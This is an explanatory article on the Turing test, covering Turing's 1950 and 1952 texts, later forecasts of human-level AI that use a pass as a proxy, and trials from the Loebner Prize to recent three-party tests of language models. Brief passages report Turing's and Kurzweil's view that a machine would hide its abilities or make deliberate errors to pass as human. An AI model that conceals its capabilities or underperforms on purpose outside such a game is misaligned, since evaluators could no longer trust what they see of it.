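# The Turing test as a measure of AI progress and as a target for forecasts

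## What did Turing propose, and what did he predict?

In the Turing test, a person exchanges written messages with a partner who may be a human or a computer, and the computer tries to pass for human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the best-known form of the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and called it the imitation game.

The name "Turing test" now covers any test in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and the rules vary. People use it to measure progress in artificial intelligence and to forecast the year in which a computer will pass. Such a forecast needs a pass rule, which states when a machine counts as having passed, for example when it fools a given share of people in conversations of a given length. It also needs a resolution criterion, which is the written condition that decides whether the forecast came true. "A computer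 will pass the Turing test by 2040" has no usable resolution criterion until somebody specifies the pass rule and who will run the test. Turing wrote something fairly close to a resolution criterion but only sketched a pass rule, and many later readers have mistaken his forecast for the rule.

### The game of 1950

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a party game, which in its first version has only human players.

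In the game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. Later writers usually call C the judge. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, so if asked about hair length, he may claim to have a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can say that she is the real woman, but the man can say the same. Both players answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge can't tell them apart by voice. At the end, the judge must say either that X is the man and Y the woman or the reverse, so a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

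Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. Taken literally, this means a computer pretends to be a woman while a real woman is the other player, and some commentators have read the test this way. Later in the paper, though, Turing restated the question, asking whether a single digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme could play A satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing ever meant the machine to impersonate a woman in particular, and the restatement is good evidence for this view. Copeland uses the term "foil" for the human player with whom the judge compares the machine. What is now called the three-party test has a machine, a foil and a judge who chooses between them.

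The judge may raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34957 and 70764, answering 105621 instead of 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. The machine may therefore lie, though the human player has no reason to. The players communicate by typing so that their bodies don't affect the result. Turing argued that nobody should fail for lacking human skin, any more than a man should fail for losing a race to an aeroplane.

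The 1950 paper also contains a two-party form of the test, in which the judge questions one hidden partner and has to say "human" or "machine" instead of choosing between two candidates. It appears briefly in Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of felt emotion. Turing imagined an examiner questioning the sonnet-writing machine about its choice of words. He remarked that examiners already play the game without player B, in what they call a viva voce, to discover whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. Turing had tried a much narrower version earlier. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that in 1948 he described a little experiment in which a person plays chess against a program and against a human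 and may find it hard to tell them apart.

### A criterion, and no definition

Turing called the game a criterion. He did not define thinking as success in it, although writers often say he did. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet play badly because its thinking is so unlike a man's. On Copeland's reading, which the text supports, success in the game is arguably enough for thinking, but thinking does not require it.

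The distinction matters for an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two early figures in computing, raised in 1956. A machine could in principle store a finite but enormous table of ready-made replies and get through any conversation of fixed length by looking up the next line, which hardly anyone would call thinking. Copeland answers in his introduction to Turing that this defeats a definition, which has to hold in every conceivable world. It doesn't defeat a criterion, which only has to work in the actual world, where no computer could store and search such a table in reasonable time. That seems right, although it makes the test's value depend on what machines can feasibly do.

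Turing was less clear about why success in the game should matter. Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sets out three answers that philosophers have given on his behalf. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinker does. On an inductive view, success is evidence that the machine has reproduced the relevant features of a thinking brain. Proudfoot's own proposal is that a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinker, and she can cite a 1948 remark in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Turing's paper does not settle which of these views he held, so a forecast of when machines will pass leaves open what passing would show.

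### Three statements that readers run together

In 1950, Turing proposed a standard of comparison and made two forecasts, one about machines and one about language. Later accounts often merge these three claims into one.

Turing first set a standard by asking whether the judge errs as often in games between a machine and a human as in games between a man and a woman. The machine's win rate, *m*, is the proportion of conversations in which the judge takes the machine for the human. A machine does well if *m* is at least as large as *w*, the share of games between a man and a woman in which the judge errs. Turing gave no figure for *w*, so an experimenter would have to measure it. The standard would be low if men turned out to be poor at imitating women.

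Scholars disagree about the purpose of the man-and-woman game. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, argues in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that it only confuses the reader, because a man who wins has not become a woman, whereas Turing wanted to say that a good enough imitation of intelligence is as good as the real thing. Copeland's introduction to Turing treats the game as part of the scoring procedure. Turing's text supports Copeland where it introduces the machine, since one of the two questions that Turing said replace "Can machines think?" is whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man and woman. But his restatement a few pages later drops the comparison and asks only that the machine play "satisfactorily", without setting a standard for that.

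Turing makes his forecast about machines much later, in the section where he answers his critics. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ could be programmed to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Since the interrogator is either right or wrong, the machine would win at least 30 per cent of the time.

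The text shows that Turing meant the 70 per cent figure as a prediction rather than a pass rule. He introduced the passage as a statement of his own beliefs and went on to defend publishing conjectures, so long as the writer marks them as such. He later said that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Waiting makes sense for a prediction, which may turn out true or false, but not for a pass rule, which people simply adopt. The storage figure also makes sense as a guess about the computers of 2000, but it would be a strange requirement in a test of thinking. Turing also never said that a machine thinks if it leaves the judge right 70 per cent of the time.

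Turing's forecast and his comparison with the man-and-woman game also set different thresholds. Suppose a machine fools judges in 30 per cent of games, as Turing forecast. It beats his standard if judges are wrong in 20 per cent of man-and-woman games, but falls short if they are wrong in 40 per cent. The forecast could therefore come true while the machine failed the comparison, or the reverse. Neither threshold need be near 50 per cent, the error rate expected if judges guessed at random.

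Turing's 70 per cent figure comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a study of machines that imitate particular individuals, notes. Some people use the figure as a pass mark, as the organisers of a much-publicised contest did in 2014, and Proudfoot records this as one of several scoring rules in circulation. Using it has some justification, because experimenters need a threshold and this is the only passage in which Turing attached numbers to playing well. But the rule is the experimenter's choice and cannot fairly be presented as Turing's.

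The storage figure of 10⁹ is the part of the forecast for which Turing gave reasons. He measured storage in binary digits, so the figure comes to about 125 megabytes. By his count, the Manchester machine held about 165,000 digits, roughly one six-thousandth of that figure, and the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held about twice that figure. Estimates for the brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. He leaned towards the low end and guessed that the brain used most of its storage for visual memories, which is why he added that 10⁹ should do "at any rate against a blind man". He expected engineers to supply the hardware and saw the real problem as programming. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working for fifty years might just finish the program, if they discarded none of their work. He preferred to build a simple "child" machine and teach it. He gave much less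 support for the forecast's fifty-year timescale, and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

His third claim follows directly on the second. Turing called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Nevertheless, he believed that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is a forecast about how people talk. It could come true without any machine doing well in the game, if people grew used to speaking loosely, and it could fail even if machines fooled every judge. The obvious way to check it is an opinion survey. Turing had dismissed such surveys on his first page, but as a way to find out whether machines think. Anyone who treats the three claims as one prediction, "machines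 will think by 2000", attributes to Turing a statement that he considered meaningless.

### The 1952 broadcast

Turing discussed the test again in a BBC radio programme recorded on 10 January 1952, with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who acted as chairman. No recording survives, so the words come from the script. The Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6* contains two typescript copies of it, with broadcast dates of 14 and 23 January. The speakers were reading prepared remarks, as Proudfoot explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, so what Turing said about dates was probably deliberate.

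*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) changed the rules by replacing the lone interrogator with a jury, whose members Turing did not want to be experts on machines. Each juror questions one hidden partner at a time, which makes this a two-party test. The jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the partner really is a man. Turing included real men because jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might otherwise answer "machine" every time without proper thought. The three-party game avoids this problem because the judge has to pick one of the two players as the human.

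To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not say how large a proportion. In describing what counts as passing, he mentioned neither the comparison with a man imitating a woman nor the 70 per cent figure. If he had regarded 70 per cent as the pass mark, he would probably have repeated it here. The jury may ask anything, and its questions need not be real questions, any more than a barrister's in court. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Turing again declined to define thinking, and he suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" to avoid begging the question.

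In 1952, Newman raised the case of a machine that would stand a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing said it was at least 100 years away, which means 2052 or later. Proudfoot concludes in IEEE Spectrum that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She is right that his 1950 forecast did not say "pass", but that forecast is hard to reconcile with his 1952 answer. The 1950 game also let the judge ask about almost any subject, and a machine that fools the judge three times in ten surely stands some chance.

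The most likely explanation for the difference is that Newman and Turing had in mind a much harder test than five minutes with an average interrogator, either a longer one or one with a higher bar for success. Turing may also have become more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him so. Either way, Turing's predictions put a modest performance in a short conversation at about 2000 and a strong performance at least half a century later.

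### What Turing left open

Turing's 1950 forecast works better as a resolution criterion than many later forecasts. It specifies an approximate date, a type of judge, a time limit, a level of accuracy and a size of computer, but it lacks several details an experimenter would need to score it.

Turing did not fully specify who counts as an average interrogator. In 1950 hardly anyone had typed to a computer, and a judge who talks to one daily may be better or worse at spotting it. His 1952 remark about machine experts narrows the possibilities but does not settle the question. He specified even less about the foil, the human the machine is compared with. A foil may be eloquent or terse, a child or an adult, a native speaker or a beginner, and Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that changing the human can make the machine's task harder or easier.

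Turing mentioned five minutes only in his forecast. He never said how long a decisive test should last or that it needed a time limit, so judges might continue until they felt sure. He also did not say how often the machine had to win to pass. Besides the 70 per cent reading and the man-and-woman baseline, Proudfoot lists accounts on which the machine passes if it persuades the judge more often than chance would.

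Turing also did not specify the number of games, which matters because chance has more effect on the result of a small trial. He imagined only "a number of interrogators" and statistics on how often they were right. Suppose a machine would fool judges 20 per cent of the time in the long run, well short of the forecast 30 per cent. In a trial of ten independent games, it would still fool three or more judges, and so appear to meet the forecast, about one time in three. In a trial of a hundred games, it would reach 30 per cent only about one time in a hundred.

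## How has the test been used to forecast machine intelligence?

Turing forecast how often a machine would fool a judge. Most later forecasters wanted to know when machines would match human intelligence in general, and many of them used the year a machine would first pass the test as a proxy. This spares them from defining intelligence, but it works only if machines pass the test at about the time they reach human-level intelligence.

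### How a pass came to stand for human-level AI

Turing had offered his test as a criterion, but by 1956 McCarthy and Shannon were calling it "the Turing definition of thinking". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), a paper about the test's influence on AI, links their phrase to the definition of "the AI problem" they had written a year earlier with Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester. They defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A test in which people judge a machine by its behaviour suits that goal. In the late 1960s Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick and Arthur Clarke on the screenplay of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its computer, HAL, can pass the test and also runs a spaceship, so audiences saw fluent conversation and general competence in the same machine. In a 2013 interview, however, Minsky called the test "a joke, sort of".

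The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in a February 1993 magazine column, *The virtual book revisited*, that computer scientists and philosophers now accepted that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent. This overstated the agreement among philosophers, some of whom still reject that inference. Kurzweil added that something intelligent might not be able to pass, since dolphins may be intelligent and can't take the test. If he was right on both points, machine intelligence would arrive no later than the first pass, but it could arrive years earlier. A forecast that no machine will pass before 2050 would therefore not imply that no machine will be intelligent before then.

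### Kurzweil's dates, 1990 to 2024

Kurzweil has been forecasting for more than thirty years that a machine will pass the Turing test. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), in the part titled *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, he described the test as a way of "certifying machine intelligence". In another part, *Passing the Turing Test*, he argued that the pass would not come on a single day. He wrote two imaginary news reports. In one, the whole field celebrates a program that has passed. In the other, which he thought much more likely, experts complain that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time.

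Kurzweil expected progress in four stages. In the first, which had already begun, computers arguably matched people in narrow fields such as diagnosis or chess. In the second, by about 2000, they would indisputably do so in a wide variety of tasks. In the third, during the following decade, a single system would arguably pass the full test, though people would argue about the methods for several decades more. In the fourth, "sometime between 2020 and 2070", no reasonable person familiar with the field would doubt that computers could pass.

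Kurzweil also wrote that Turing had this undisputed pass in mind for the year 2000. Turing's actual forecast, with its 30 per cent win rate, was much more modest. It is closer to a pass with naive judges and little time, which Kurzweil considered nearly possible in 1990. Kurzweil's range for the undisputed pass falls 70 to 120 years after Turing's paper. Since Turing had allowed fifty years, Kurzweil calculated that Turing would be off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4, but Turing had not forecast an undisputed pass.

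Kurzweil's (1991) *Library Journal* column *Machine Intelligence* retold the forecast as a story narrated from 2020. In the 2000s, the makers of TIM, a University of Texas program, present it as the first to pass the test, but even leaders of the field reject the claim because the judge was inexperienced and the interviews were short. In 2020 the university announces a new version, which Minsky hails, though Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, remains unconvinced. The story thus places a widely praised pass at the very start of the range given in the book.

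*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was the first to replace the fifty-year range with a single year, 2029, near the early end of that range. Kurzweil had been warier of such precision in the 1993 column. He had predicted that computers would match the brain's processing power by 2019, but remarked that he should have said 2020, so as not to suggest that anyone could be so exact.

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 ever since. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated that date. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book gave a separate date of about 2045 for the Singularity, the much larger transformation in which he expects people to merge with their machines. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that his first book had predicted a pass in the first half of the twenty-first century, but the range he printed in 1990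 ended twenty years later than that.

Kurzweil also made a subtler change to what the date refers to. In 1990 he predicted when informed people would agree that machines can pass the test. In 2005, in a passage he quoted again in 2014, he wrote that by the time a broad consensus exists, "the actual threshold will have long since been achieved", and his 2029 forecast seems to be about this threshold. If experts first agree in 2040, the 1990 forecast would be right, since 2040 falls within its range. The 2029 forecast might be right too, because its defenders could say that machines had crossed the threshold eleven years before anyone agreed. The written rules of Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor limit this argument, but only for the bet.

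Kurzweil has always expected a machine that passes the test to have broad abilities. The last stage he described in 1990 already included "many other intelligent activities" at human level or above. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a machine that passes a "valid" test has mastered language and common sense as people have them. He also argued that such a machine would have to hide its abilities, because solving every mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was an AI. He concluded that by the time AIs can pass, they will far exceed the best humans in most fields.

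Other descriptions of the forecast omit the test. The jacket of the 2024 book credits Kurzweil with predicting that computers would reach "human-level intelligence by 2029". The introduction to Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) describes the bet as being about whether artificial intelligence "will be achieved by 2029". According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that AI will match people at everything they can do by the same year. This last prediction is much stronger than a prediction of indistinguishability in typed conversation, because a machine could achieve that by 2029 and still be unable to nurse patients or repair roofs.

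Kurzweil moves between two targets, passing the Turing test and reaching human-level intelligence, when he compares his forecast with others. In his 2024 book, he compared his date of 2029 with estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus and with a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. He presented the gap of about thirty years with the survey as evidence of how optimistic his forecast had seemed. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in the question, because an expert could expect a machine to pass the test in 2029 and human-level intelligence to arrive in 2060 without contradiction. Kurzweil would reply that a valid pass requires human-level intelligence. In 2014 he wrote that the test, with the right rules, is the right way to assess such intelligence.

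### Four milestones in one survey

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed specialists on whether they expected AI to pass the Turing test and reach human level at the same time. Twenty-one people took part at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, the researchers adapted their questionnaire from earlier studies that collected expert judgements, in particular one by Morgan, Adams and Keith (2006).

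The questionnaire covered four milestones for AI. The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) lists them as passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality scientific work, and surpassing the human level. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the second milestone as passing an online third-grade test, which is narrower because a program might do well in an exam and still reason worse than a child. Respondents gave dates at several levels of confidence, as well as a best guess that assumed unchanged funding. Neither summary specifies a time limit for the Turing test or how often the AI must be taken for a human, so two respondents who both wrote "2030" may have had different tests in mind.

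A blog post on the results, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reported that fifteen of the twenty-one respondents expected a pass by the 2040s. A significant share answered "never" to some questions, most often to the one about superhuman AI. Baum and colleagues reported that the experts strongly disagreed about the timing and order of the milestones.

The order in which respondents expected the milestones to arrive affects how well a pass works as a proxy for human-level AI. They agreed that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as another milestone, but they disagreed about the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass would have to conceal how clever it was. Another thought the two needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that passing also required the machine to fake human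 irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third suggested that the third-grade milestone might come first. If Nobel-quality science is easier, a machine could be making major discoveries while still failing the test, so the year of the first pass would be a late date for human-level AI, whereas it would be an early date if the pass came before Nobel-quality science.

Twenty-one people at one conference are too few to show which order AI researchers as a whole expected, and people who attend a conference on general intelligence probably think it more achievable than their colleagues do. But the survey does show that even specialists who shared an interest in the same goal did not agree on where the Turing test fell on the way to it. The survey's title nevertheless refers only to "human-level AI", and Baum and colleagues concluded from the results as a whole that people should take seriously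 the possibility of reaching it in the near term.

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked about human-level machine intelligence directly, without using the Turing test. Participants at an Oxford conference in January 2011 gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of its being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The survey received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent, and two of them implied that it would never happen. Asking directly avoids the question of whether a machine would pass the test before or after reaching human-level intelligence. However, respondents must judge for themselves what "human level" means, and the Turing test was attractive because it avoided that difficulty.

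### One year for every forecast

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the largest early attempt to study such forecasts together. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the database at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI.

The forecasters had predicted dates for different things, so Armstrong gave each forecast in the list a single year, which he called its "median human-level AI estimate". He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged, arguing that the list contained few forecasts of either kind and about as many of one as of the other.

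The procedure converts Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of "between 2020 and 2070" to 2045, and his 1999 forecast to 2029. The sixteen-year difference comes partly from a change of mind and partly from comparing the middle of a range with a deadline. Wording adds more uncertainty, because Armstrong had to decide whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant an end date or a range. In a forecast made in 1999, that phrase would be recorded as 2029 if read as an end date, or about 2014, the midpoint, if read as a range.

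The procedure can also make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters both expect a pass in 2035 and superhuman AI in 2060, but one publishes only the first date and the other only the second. In the database, they then appear to disagree by twenty-five years. Forecasts of lesser and greater machines may cancel out in an average, but they widen the spread, and Armstrong and Sotala took the wide spread as strong evidence that experts were forecasting badly. They found that gaps of fifty years were common. Differences in target probably don't explain gaps that large, since Armstrong found few forecasts explicitly about lesser or greater machines, but they could explain some of the smaller ones.

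Whether Turing's forecast came true can depend on how it is described. Armstrong and Sotala describe it in their opening paragraph as an estimate of "a 30% pass rate" by 2000, and a page later, in a list of examples, as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". A program that reached Turing's figure by 2000 would have made the first description true, but it would have made the second true only if that figure counted as passing, and Turing never stated a rule for passing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats both descriptions.

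Armstrong and Sotala wanted to put every prediction into a form that observation could confirm or refute, and they readily accepted Kurzweil's forecast that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" as one where "there is no need to change anything". They contrasted it with a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader must first work out what would count as an Omega point. Kurzweil's claim is clearer, since it concerns how a machine behaves and readers know roughly what it means. But a reader must still work out what counts as a pass. Kurzweil was among the first to point this out, and by his own account he and Kapor needed months to agree on rules for the same claim.

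### Twenty years away, and an error in the spreadsheet

After reducing each forecast to one year, Armstrong and Sotala measured how far ahead it placed human-level AI. The most common range was 16 to 25 years, which included 21 of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent). They suggested, as others had before them, that forecasters choose a date about twenty years away because it makes their work look relevant, yet few people will be able to hold them to it during their careers. Fifteen forecasts that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s, showed a similar pattern.

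The clustering is real but moderate, since almost two thirds of the forecasts lay outside the band. A forecast can also move into the band when someone repeats the same date years later. Kurzweil predicted 2029 in 1999, when it was thirty years away, and again in 2005, when it was twenty-four years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

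Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, came from a misread column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, writing for the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have eight columns recording how each forecaster had reached a date, including one labelled "expert authority". That label applied to 62 forecasts, the same as the supposed number of experts. Sotala thought the column must have been misread this way, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

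The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a "non-expert". Grace found five people, including Kurzweil, who appeared in both groups because the database held several of their forecasts. She also found Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, among the non-experts and Brad Darrach, a journalist, among the experts.

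The correction removes the claim that experts forecast no differently from anyone else, and the separate percentages for the two groups. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in their 2014 paper, two years before Grace's correction. The clustering in the whole database does not depend on the column, because 34 of the 95 forecasts fall between 16 and 25 years ahead however they are grouped. The test of whether forecasters expect AI just before they die does not depend on it either. Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument from psychology that does not rely on the database. Experts judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast the arrival of AI do neither.

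For Grace's article, Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the kind of person who had made them.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with AGI researchers the most optimistic and futurists not far behind. This gives some support to the suspicion that the AGI-09 sample leaned towards early dates. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The preference is weak among AI researchers outside AGI, since nearly as many of their forecasts lay more than 75 years ahead. The band in this table is also fifteen years wide, compared with ten in the 2012 paper.

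## What happened when machines took the test?

For nearly three decades, the best-known Turing test contest offered a prize for passing, and no program ever won it. About six years after the contest ended, judges in a controlled experiment picked a language model over a real person as the human in almost three games out of four. Language models had improved greatly in the meantime, but the trials also differed in who judged, how long the judges had, which machine they questioned and what instructions it had received. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement between recent results.

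### The Loebner Prize, 1991 to 2019

The businessman Hugh Loebner funded the annual contest. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes its three awards. The best program each year won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars, even if it fooled no judges. The silver medal, worth $25,000, was for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test. The gold medal, worth $100,000, was for passing the "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body as well as conversation. The organisers varied the length of the conversations between 5 and 25 minutes over the years, but no program ever won silver or gold.

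In the early contests, each hidden player, human or machine, had a single topic announced beforehand, and the rules required judges to chat naturally and avoid trickery. This made the test much easier than Turing's, since programmers could prepare for one subject. The first winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, which excused replies that had little to do with the question. The organisers later dropped the single-topic rule.

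In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the first contest had no clear purpose and came far too early, because a prize helps a field only when the goal is just beyond what engineers can do. Nobody in 1991 was close to building a machine that could converse like a person. Competitors therefore did better by exploiting the judges' readiness to assume a person had written the words than by working on how machines understand language. This is a fair criticism of the bronze medal, which somebody won every year whether or not the programs had improved, so the list of winners is a poor record of progress. The unclaimed silver medal is better evidence because its standard did not depend on how good the other entries were.

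The Loebner contest stopped after 2019. Rob Wortham, co-director of the British society that had hosted it since 2014, said that Loebner had died and the money had run out (Biever 2023, *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*). ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so no Loebner judge questioned a program of that kind.

### One partner at a time

The early trials of language models used the two-party test. In 2023, an online game called "Human or Not?" gave each player two minutes to judge whether a hidden partner was a person or a bot. Players took turns sending short messages. The designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and had some of them leave mid-game. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month and held over 10 million conversations.

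Players were right about their partner in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against a bot, so the bots had a win rate of 40 per cent. Since 68 per cent is an average over both kinds of game, players must have recognised human partners more than 68 per cent of the time. The bots therefore passed as human much less often than people did. Even this comparison may make the bots look more convincing than they were. Temtsin and colleagues point out that both people in a human pair were trying to identify each other, and either could pretend to be a bot to mislead the other. Every person who did this successfully lowered the human score against which the bots were compared.

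Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran slower and more controlled versions of the two-party test. In their first study, published in 2024, GPT-4 with its best prompt reached a win rate of 49.7 per cent. Wellyanto and colleagues note that this fell short of the 66 per cent that real people achieved. Their second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, written with two more colleagues, compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 and with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. Judges talked to one partner for five minutes and took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time. In a replication, a later model, GPT-4o, won about three quarters of 63 games.

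In these games, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were prompted to play someone young and a bit sassy who didn't know much and was bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues compare this persona with Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy in 2014. In both cases, a judge may forgive a weak answer because it suits the character. This is a reasonable worry about what the machine demonstrated, but less of an objection to the claim that judges were fooled, since Turing allowed the machine to use tricks.

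### Machine against foil

Jones and Bergen moved to the three-party test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In this version, the judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of with a general idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen circulated their first results in March 2025, and PNAS published the study in May 2026 with an additional set of longer games.

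Jones and Bergen recruited two groups of participants. The first was 126 psychology undergraduates at their university, with an average age of about 21, who received course credit. The second, which served as a replication of the first, was 158 people with an average age of about 39, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded them publicly in advance and could not quietly change them to fit the results.

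Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and each side had to wait for a reply before sending another. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that speed would not give it away. After five minutes, or sooner if they were ready, the judge said which player they thought was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages over about four minutes, so the judge asked each player roughly four questions.

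The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. All three language models received at least a basic prompt telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. It also contained the instructions that the human players had seen, recent news, and details that participants would share, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. For some games, Jones and Bergen added a persona prompt to GPT-4.5 and Llama, telling the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona and these two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. The results therefore show what two of the best available combinations could do, rather than how a typical model with a typical prompt would perform.

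The win rates were as follows.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent, the rate expected if judges were guessing. GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed in both groups when given the persona prompt. However, any machine would pass if judges were inattentive and really did guess. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and judges in both groups usually identified it as the machine, so they were paying at least some attention. A small sample also makes passing easier. In the Prolific group, GPT-4.5 without the persona won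 only 42 per cent of its 76 games, which was still not significantly below 50 per cent.

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona has neither problem. Its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, which would be very unlikely if the judges were guessing. They had some consistent basis for telling the two players apart, and it led them to pick the machine as the human. Llama's win rate was significantly above 50 per cent only in the Prolific group.

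Jones and Bergen think a machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each player with their own picture of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted the picture of a person better than many real people did. They add that the machine had instructions to play a particular character and the foils did not, so the foils might have done as well if told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

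### The persona and the questions

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73 to 36 per cent, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The basic prompt still explained the test and the model's goal. The model could evidently write like a convincing person but did not work out for itself what sort of person to be. Bergen makes the same distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying the models may be less able to figure out what it would take to appear human-like.

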